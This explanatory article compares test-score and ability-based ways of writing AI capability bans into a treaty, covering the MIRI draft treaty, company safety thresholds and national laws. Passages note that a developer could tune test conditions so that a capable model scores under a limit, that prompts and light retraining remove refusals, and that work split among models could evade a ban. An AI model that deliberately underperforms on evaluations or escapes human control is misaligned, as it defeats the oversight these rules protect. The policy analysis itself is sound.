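# Defining prohibited AI capabilities in a treaty: by test score or by underlying ability

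## What are the two ways to write an AI capability limit into a treaty?

A capability limit forbids AI systems that can do more than a stated amount. A system over the limit is unlawful even if its owner has no harmful plans for it and never lets anyone else use it. Supporters fear that very capable systems could help people make biological weapons or escape human control. They want an international agreement because a developer facing a strict law in one country could move to another.

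The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. More than 300 public figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, have signed it, urging governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

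Negotiators in those talks would have to choose between two kinds of wording. A **test-based definition** names a test and a score, and a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) violates the limit when it reaches that score. An **ability-based definition** describes something a model must not be able to do, regardless of which evidence shows that it can.

### Why the limit needs a line, and who applies it

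Ability comes in degrees, so someone has to pick a point on the scale before anyone can act on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit held at the AI Action Summit, compares this to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. A **capability threshold** is the level of AI ability at which a treaty, law or company policy imposes a duty or a ban.

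AI companies already use such thresholds in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common type in those policies and gives the example of a system that provides clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Under a company policy, the company must usually add safeguards when a model crosses the threshold, whereas the treaties considered here would prohibit anyone from having the model.

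The same brief explains that thresholds have to be set in advance because safeguards against severe risks can take a long time to build, and decisions tend to become ad hoc without a fixed threshold. Treaties also need early thresholds to prevent disputes over interpretation. If two rival states don't discuss what is forbidden until one of them has built a powerful model, each will favour the interpretation that suits it.

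Developers would apply the line first and with the least information, because they must judge whether a model will cross it before they finish training it. Governments would apply it next. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* expect states to write the agreement into domestic law, license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. They also suggest an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop standard auditing methods and check compliance independently.

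An **expert panel** is the technical body that would judge, under a treaty, whether a model crossed the line. Its work matters most when a finding is contested, for example when one state accuses another of sheltering a forbidden model and the accused state denies it. The panel must then answer yes or no, although the accused state holds much of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine that a threshold has been crossed as an open question even for companies that judge their own models with full access to them.

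### How testers measure what a model can do

An **evaluation suite** is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules. A suite for software work might contain 200 faulty programs, each with an automatic check for whether a repair works. The score is the share of tasks the model completes.

A language model on its own only produces text. To repair a program, it needs other software that lets it open files, run code, read the error message and try again. Testers call this software the **harness**. It includes the model's tools and memory, and sets the time limit and number of attempts. A score therefore measures how a model performs in a particular harness.

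**Elicitation** is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. They may rewrite the instructions, supply worked examples, improve the tools or give the model extra training on similar tasks. A very able model may score low if testers do little of this.

Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of 200 tasks and completes 104 of them, a score of 52%. With five attempts per task and a longer time limit, the same model completes 128, a score of 64%. If the legal limit is 60%, the model is lawful under the first set of test conditions and forbidden under the second. A developer could therefore get a lower score by changing the test conditions instead of the model. Participants in the workshop behind *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* left open the question of how to reduce such gaming.

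### Clause T and Clause A

Two invented clauses make the comparison concrete.

> **Clause T.** Each party shall prohibit any AI model that scores 60% or more on Suite S, version 1, run under Protocol P.

> **Clause A.** Each party shall prohibit any AI model able to complete, without human help, software research projects that would take a skilled person a month, as shown by any reliable evidence.

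Suite S is a set of software research tasks. Its designers chose 60% because they took that score as a sign of the ability that Clause A describes. The words "version 1" fix the tasks, since a revised suite would be a different test. Protocol P fixes the harness and the elicitation, meaning which tools the model gets, how long it may work, how many attempts count, and how hard the testers must try to raise the result.

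Under Clause T, the panel confirms that the model on the test machine is the model in dispute, confirms that the testers followed Protocol P, and reads the score. Scores vary a little from run to run, but two competent panels should usually agree, and a developer can run the same test in private to find out whether its model is within the limit. The panel cannot consider any other evidence. If a company's own records show its model finishing month-long projects unaided, but the model scores 58%, the panel has to find it lawful. Clause T also only works alongside a duty to submit models for testing, because an untested model has no score.

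Under Clause A the panel may consider any evidence, including results on Suite S or any other suite, logs of work inside the company, statements from staff, and what the model does after release. It also has to interpret nearly every phrase. For example, it may have to decide whether a model that finishes one such project in ten attempts is "able" to do it, whether an engineer who restarts a crashed program has given "human help", and how long a skilled person would need for a project that no person has attempted. Clause A keeps the panel focused on the danger the parties had in mind, but it leaves developers much less certain where the line is before an expensive training run.

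Both clauses permit a weak model, and both probably forbid a very strong one. They give different results in two situations. In the first, a developer trains a model heavily on tasks like those in Suite S, so that it scores 70% but fails at any real project lasting a month. Clause T forbids that model, though Clause A permits it. In the second, a model handles month-long projects well but scores 50% because the tools in Protocol P suit it badly, so Clause A forbids it and Clause T permits it. Permitting the second model is the worse error for preventing harm, and a developer who knows the test in advance has a motive to make a capable model score low.

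### Limits on inputs, uses and outcomes

Both clauses limit what a model can do. A treaty could instead limit what goes into a model, what people do with it, or what harm results, and the panel would have to establish a different fact for each.

| What the treaty limits | Invented example | What the panel must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | No training run may use more than a stated amount of computing | How much computing the developer used |
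| Capability | Clause T or Clause A | What the model scores, or what it can do |
| Use | No state may let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon | What role the system had in the decision |
| Outcome | No state may cause a power cut in another state by means of AI | What harm occurred, and whether an AI system caused it |

The usual input limit is a cap on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. This is convenient because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, compute has so far tended to rise with ability, which makes it a rough stand-in for risk. Better training methods weaken that link. A compute limit can allow a small model with dangerous abilities and prohibit a large one with harmless abilities, so a developer could obey the limit and still build the model that Clause A forbids. The Forum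 regards compute thresholds as, at best, a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

A limit on use leaves the model lawful and restricts what people do with it. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the Red Cross and other supporters want a limit of this kind, with rules on when armed forces may use such weapons and against whom. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that on 21 November 2026 the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Convention works by consensus, so the text leaves open whether any rules will be binding. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) described the result as two more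 years for proposals that could turn out to be optional. A use limit doesn't require states to measure a model's ability, but they can still fail to agree on one.

An outcome ban also avoids that problem, but it takes effect only after the harm. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar term, "outcome-based thresholds", for a different approach, in which a developer names an intolerable outcome, describes how someone might use a model to cause it, and tests whether the model would uniquely enable that plan. This approach still assesses a capability, though one tied to a particular harm, so a panel would face the same choice between a score and a broader judgment.

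Some industries limit the probability of harm directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration caps the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely at one in a billion per flight hour. Some participants at the OECD workshop doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, since developers have little data on past incidents and the systems are general-purpose. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when discussion of its thresholds began. For now, the Forum finds capability thresholds easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to danger than compute is, but it concedes that alone they can miss how people will use a system after its release.

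Real proposals often mix these categories. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* separates limits on AI uses from limits on AI behaviours, meaning what systems can do. Yet one of its examples of a use limit covers using systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" to manipulate large populations. A panel applying this rule would need to assess both the system's ability and the user's conduct.

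### Where the talks stand in December 2026

No treaty in force contains Clause T, Clause A or anything close to them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI, but the organisers of the Global Call describe it as essentially technology-neutral. They had hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations on red lines or a group of willing states would launch them. In early December, governments had not reached the agreement the Global Call's signatories asked for.

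After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Such a channel needs a threshold for its use, and the two governments had not published one.

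An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) treats the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to make rivals more transparent to each other, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It concludes that the arrangement is not arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement. It adds that a stricter deal would be difficult because cheating would be hard to detect and states are reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. Both problems would hinder a panel under either clause, since the panel would depend on the accused state for access to the model or its records.

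US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would make it easier to agree on something like Protocol P, but exchanging them would not commit either government to a limit.

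Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), records that Xi wanted more communication, the prevention of security risks and AI kept under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always have a part in military decisions made with AI. This is a limit on use, and VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Trump's position on regulation is unclear. VOA quoted him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, The Epoch Times, 2026) quoted him as wanting "reasonable regulations" with China, provided that they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

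On 30 November, OpenAI, an AI developer, proposed limiting ability itself. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They proposed basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each successive piece of a text. A lower figure is better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

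A perplexity threshold would resemble Clause T because a fixed procedure would produce a number. That number depends on the text testers choose and on how the model divides words into pieces, so an agreement would have to specify the text and a common unit. Perplexity is also a less direct measure of the feared ability than Suite S, since predicting text is a different task from completing a research project. OpenAI did not name a figure, and it accepted that interpreting shared standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", which brings back some of Clause A's uncertainty. Its proposal concerns standards among developers, and no government has adopted it.

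On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted an agreement on AI from the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee them. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the contents of his proposed "Manchester Compact", none of which limits AI ability: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. The institute is due to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before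 the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. On 4 December Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, reported that few people knew what form it would take. Britain was likely to begin with private talks and avoid any substantial move in Miami, where it takes over the G20 presidency from the United States.

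## How do draft treaties, laws and company policies word the limit today?

Governments have not yet negotiated a ban on AI abilities, but a research institute has drafted one. AI companies have written thresholds into their own safety policies, and some countries have put related prohibitions into laws and guidelines. Most of these texts define the limit by an ability or an amount of computing power, and hardly any name a test and a score, as Clause T does.

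### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers fear that superhuman AI, built with current methods, would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan to prevent this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops large training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some research until developers can build such systems safely, which could take decades.

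Article I of the draft treaty bars states from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, or seeking to do so. Article II defines it as an AI so far beyond humans in its thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like Clause A, this definition is based on ability, but it is much harder to apply. Testers can give a model a month-long research project and see whether it finishes, but they can't have it try to destroy humanity. An expert panel would have to infer that ability from lesser achievements, and the definition doesn't specify which ones would count.

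A second rule in the same article avoids most of this difficulty. If someone develops AI without authorisation from the treaty's international agency and in breach of the limits in Article IV, the parties must assume that the aim is to create superintelligence. Article I forbids seeking superintelligence as well as building it, so the assumed aim is enough for a violation. The panel only has to establish whether the agency approved the work and whether the work exceeded the limits. It doesn't need to examine a model and could reach a finding before the training run ends.

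A **presumption** treats one fact as proving another unless someone shows the contrary. Article II is stricter because it states no exception. A developer that broke the limits while training a weather model could not clear itself by showing that the model only forecasts rain. It would have needed to ask for authorisation first. A superintelligent model would violate Article I even if it stayed within the limits, and the panel would then have to apply the definition that nobody can test.

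### Why MIRI counts computing operations

Article IV limits an input to training, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the figures. The agreement forbids using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need a declaration, advance approval and monitoring. People may keep using models that predate the agreement, including those trained above the limit. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A run at the 10²⁴ limit would cost around a million dollars.

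*Article II* includes wording meant to stop developers from lowering their count of computing operations. It defines a "training run" to include fine-tuning and any other process that adjusts the model's parameters. Because computers can do the same arithmetic with longer or shorter numbers, inspectors would use the raw number of operations or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

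Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of AI processor. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a developer using them to avoid monitoring would have to run them at full speed for about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. MIRI thinks someone might notice so long a run, but concedes that inspectors probably can't detect clusters of this size reliably.

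MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but it objects that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when the model may be impossible to contain. A developer can check a compute limit before training, so it is harder to break by accident, and outsiders can verify compliance by monitoring chips. This argument applies to Clause T as much as to Clause A, because compliance with either can be checked only on a finished model.

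MIRI accepts, as the Frontier Model Forum does, that compute is only a rough guide to ability. It adds that researchers are unsure how later training, or extra computing while the model answers, affects performance. It also admits that nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take. It calls the choice of 10²⁴ operations a gamble that this is too few to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

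Delay makes the gamble worse. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and it imagines the agreement taking effect in one to two years. At that rate, after two years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ achieve today, which is more than either of the two models above used. MIRI suspects that the real trend is faster. A fixed compute limit alone would therefore permit more capable models every year, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms, and MIRI wants the parties to be able to change the limits.

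### How three companies word their thresholds

Companies have spent more effort than anyone else on wording capability thresholds, though their thresholds are not bans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The table below paraphrases three policies: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

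| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | High: the model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | The model helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
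| New biological or chemical weapons | The model can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering or synthesis unaided | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses. Critical: it does comparable work against hardened targets with almost no human direction | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
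| Automated AI research | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than before |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. The company was still using these levels on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. A company can respond to such doubt by adding safeguards, but a treaty would have to state whether unresolved doubt counts as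 a violation.

No entry in the table names a test or a score. Most define the limit by ability, and several depend on a comparison with a baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or the pace of research in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A panel applying that wording would need to estimate both what the newer model can do and how a team would have managed without it.

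In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI rated twelve company policies against 65 criteria on a scale from 0 to 100%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on whether they state their risk thresholds in numbers. A typical threshold referred to "meaningful uplift", meaning help that makes a real difference to an attacker, without explaining how much help is meaningful. OpenAI received credit for its one-fifth figure. The ratings involve judgment, cover what companies wrote rather than what they did, and predate the third version of Anthropic's policy.

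Stelling and colleagues also describe a draft policy from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that contained specific thresholds, including for cyberattacks. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model scored above the draft's figures in cyber evaluations. The final policy came out in August without the thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it illustrates a risk for treaties. A developer that helps write a test-based limit may know that its next model will exceed it.

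### Anthropic's move away from named tests

Early versions of Anthropic's policy were closer to Clause T than the current one, because they named some of the tests in advance. Anthropic (2026) reports that within the first year its evaluators replaced the placeholder tasks the policy specified for measuring autonomy with tasks they considered better evidence. Read strictly, the policy may have required an amendment first. Version 3.4 doesn't commit to particular tests, so the company can now change them without an amendment. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It says developers should instead make a strong argument that their safeguards are adequate. Anthropic recognises that companies may judge the same argument differently, and would like independent third parties to decide which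 arguments are good enough.

Ability-based wording has also needed revision. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable attackers create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it acknowledged that many existing models already gave significant help if the phrase was read literally. Anthropic rejected that reading because it didn't match the danger the policy was meant to address, and found that the new model had not crossed the threshold. Version 3.3 of the policy, released a month later, replaced the phrase with the present wording about substituting for scarce specialists.

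The company made this change by editing its own document. Parties to a treaty would have had a dispute, with the accuser relying on the words and the accused on their purpose. Each would have had a respectable argument, because international law interprets a treaty's terms by their ordinary meaning, read in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Parties would also need one another's consent to change the text, and a state whose model had just crossed the line would have little reason to agree to a stricter version.

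Anthropic made a smaller correction to its threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic found that readers could take this to mean either that AI as a whole improves twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. It meant the first, which is a much higher bar. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, and under the current wording a developer would have to achieve something like that in one year. Doubling researchers' output would probably achieve much less, since progress also depends on how much compute they have.

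### Ability and expected harm

Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's cyber threshold capability-oriented because it depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's outcome-oriented because it depends on how much additional harm to expect. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

They calculate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They then subtract what the figure would have been without AI. Finally, they multiply by a factor for access, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for a model restricted to vetted customers, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download.

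Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, that a model raises their success rate from 10% to 15%, and that each success costs $2 million. The model adds 50 successes and $100 million in harm a year. If the developer restricts the model to vetted customers, and this cuts the added harm by 90% to $10 million, the developer goes from above a $50 million limit to below it without changing the model.

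Outcome-oriented wording therefore works well for rules about release but poorly for a ban on possessing the model. A state could keep the forbidden system in a closed laboratory and argue that expected harm was close to zero. The panel would then have to judge the state's security measures and future plans, and a change of government policy could make its finding worthless.

The money figures are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that opening the most advanced models to the public would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses, but they chose many of the inputs themselves and describe the result as an illustration. They compare it with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law. The added losses from public access exceed $1 billion across their whole range of estimates, but if only vetted customers have access, whether the losses exceed it depends on which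 estimate they use.

### A test-based proposal

Anterola and colleagues propose making company thresholds comparable by replacing some of the descriptions in them with measurements. Their example is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, while the earlier Opus 4.6 never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, completed it in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

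Their proposal would require stronger safeguards for any model that completes the attack at least once using no more than 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Both models would have met this condition. The wording is close to Clause T, and a treaty version would also need to specify the number of attempts, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

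They could not write an equivalent rule for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of modifying an agent, and models already score near the maximum on some of the planning questions. Specialists have no agreed way to test whether AI helps with preparing the agent for use or spreading it, and there are almost no modern biological attacks against which to check a prediction. Negotiators who wanted a test-based limit here would have to wait for a suitable test or use one that covers only part of the danger.

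For automated AI research, the proposed line is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues derive it by comparing the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year, which is twelve extra months. OpenAI's is fivefold speed for "several months", which gives four extra months of progress per month and so reaches twelve in three months. The two thresholds are equal only if "several months" means three.

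They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the 16.4 a year of the company's earlier models. This is well short of five times but more than double, the multiple in Anthropic's policy, although the faster pace was measured over four and a half months and not a full year. A panel could thus get different answers from the two wordings if it disagreed about how long the faster pace had to last. Anthropic's wording also requires a plausible link to automation, but the index can't show why progress sped up.

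### What national laws prohibit

Laws mostly use compute to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit. South Korea has set a compute threshold by decree, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with a large amount of compute has high-impact capabilities. Developers whose models cross these thresholds have duties such as testing and reporting, but none of the thresholds bans a model.

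SB 53 gives the wording of company safety policies some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer must publish a safety policy and faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that commits to an exact number takes on more legal risk than one whose threshold is "meaningful uplift", which may be difficult to fine. The law may therefore encourage the vague wording criticised in the ratings.

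Countries without a leading AI developer have written prohibitions of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, reviews the laws, bills, guidelines and strategies of nineteen countries and the EU. It lists 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The count excludes the United States, China, and military and national security rules.

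The researchers found prohibitions concentrated in areas where a country already had suitable law, such as criminal law or online safety rules. This helps explain why bans on capabilities are scarce, since older laws rarely had reason to address what a machine can do. An advantage of capability bans is that an authority can test for the capability before a company releases the model, while it can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

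The capability rules that do exist have little in common. Schwab and colleagues compared four ways of addressing the danger that people lose control of an AI system:

- Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates forbid systems that hurt or deceive people autonomously.
- An assessment framework in New South Wales, Australia, calls for limits on self-replication and a way to shut a system down immediately.
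- India's guidelines require human approval before a system takes critical actions on its own.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

The Emirati and Australian texts describe behaviours that testers could look for. India's rule covers how people supervise the system, and the EU's covers the developer's decisions. A model that could copy itself to other computers might break the Australian rule but comply with India's if a person approved each critical action. To combine these texts into one limit, negotiators would first have to decide whether to regulate the model, its operators or its developer.

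Existing rules on testing don't contain a ready-made Clause T either. The same survey found 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Most of those that require a particular kind of test don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or the result that would count as failure. Only two provide for "human uplift" tests, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known biological weapons both depend on that comparison.

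The gap is widest for the dangers that most concern supporters of a treaty. Participants in the Seventh Athens Roundtable, an international meeting on AI governance, judged red lines necessary in seven areas, including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition covering chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats across the twenty jurisdictions, and none covering offensive cyber capabilities.

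## What does it mean for a model to be able to do something, and what can prove it?

Clause A and most company thresholds depend on what a model is able to do. If negotiators leave "able" undefined, the expert panel will have to choose a meaning during a dispute, with each side pressing for the one that helps it. Philosophers have argued over the word for centuries, mainly in debates about free will, and much of what they found applies to AI models.

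### Success if it tried

The best-known theory of ability, the conditional analysis, holds that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. A pianist reading on a train can play the piano, because she would play if she sat down at one and tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) attributes an early form of the idea to David Hume and describes the standard objections to it.

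Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. The man would succeed in taking one if he chose to, so the conditional analysis counts him as able to take it. But he can't bring himself to choose one, and Lehrer concluded that he is unable to touch them. Another objection is that a good golfer can try an easy putt and miss. On a strict reading, the analysis counts her as unable to make that putt, although nobody would judge her ability by one miss.

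Romy Jaster deals with the golfer by defining ability as success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. A treaty using this definition would have to specify a number for the proportion and which situations are relevant. Other philosophers treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of glass, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

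Philosophers also separate general from specific ability. A trained tennis player without a racket still has the general ability to serve, though she can't serve at that moment. A capability ban has to cover general ability, since otherwise a state could comply by disconnecting a forbidden model from its tools whenever inspectors visited.

### An account of ability for models

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI. They assume, as they think most engineers already do, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. These include the wording of the instructions, the method for choosing each next word and any software around the model. On this view, a poor result in one set-up doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because another set-up might bring it out.

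The assumption also leads to false positives. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition. A model that has memorised the answers to a test can likewise score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. They say a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. In their sense, a model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, and they don't claim that models have intentions. Testers can check whether a model is trying to add by changing the question. The answer should change if they replace 23 with 24, but not if they write "the sum of" instead of a plus sign. The model that was told to say 57 fails this check because it would give the same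 answer for 24 and 34.

To judge whether a model has an ability, testers would give it many versions of the task under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs in which it was not trying to do the task. The model has the ability if its remaining outputs are reliably successful under at least one set of conditions.

These checks have exposed mistakes. Harding and Sharadin describe BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. A model that passes Suite S only through heavy practice would fail their test in the same way.

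They also argue that no benchmark can define an ability. Most abilities have no benchmark, and the tasks in a benchmark differ from the ones a model is given in use. Some abilities are hard to measure with any test written in advance. For new scientific discoveries, nobody knows the right answers beforehand, and for new pathogens, the test itself would be dangerous. These are the kinds of abilities that worry treaty supporters. The argument doesn't rule out Clause T, because states can attach a ban to a score without claiming that the score is the ability, but they would be banning a proxy.

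### What counts as trying, and which conditions stay fixed

The check for trying works well for addition because everyone agrees which changes to the question should change the answer. But for a month-long research project, almost any change to the instructions might reasonably lead to different work. Harding and Sharadin accept that their check won't suit every ability, and that testers may sometimes have to look at the computation inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which researchers proved that a model had a specific ability by tracing the circuit, a small part of its network, that produced it. Tracing the computation behind a month of varied research would be a much larger task.

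Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves its ability intact. Users can often get around the refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and a little further training can remove them. A panel following this account would ignore tests in which the model refused, so a developer could not bring a forbidden model within the limit by training it to refuse. A content filter, which is separate software that blocks harmful output, also leaves the model's general ability intact, although the product that customers use lacks that ability.

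That seems right for a ban on possession, since a thief or a new government could remove the filter. The hard case is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try. It resembles the man with the red sweets, and Harding and Sharadin concede that people would want to say the ability had gone, while their definition might still count it as present. They mention a possible repair that considers only actions "practically available" to the model. Drafters could more directly count any ability that a stated amount of extra training would restore. Harding and Sharadin suggest a similar measure, the computing needed to bring an ability out, but they regard a model with further training as a new model, so a treaty would have to specify that the restored ability counts against the original.

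Negotiators must also decide what counts as part of the model and what is a testing condition. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as its architecture and trained parameters, and treat everything else as conditions that testers may vary. When the surrounding software becomes very complex, for example by chaining many model calls together, they think it makes more sense to call the whole system a new model. The owner of a system of many cooperating models could use this view to argue that no single model in it can do the prohibited work.

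### What an ability clause must fix

A claim that a model can do something is incomplete unless it includes the task, the tools and helpers, the budget, the number of attempts and the success rate.

| Element | What the drafters must decide | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which projects count, and how closely a panel's sample must resemble them | Each side picks the examples that suit it |
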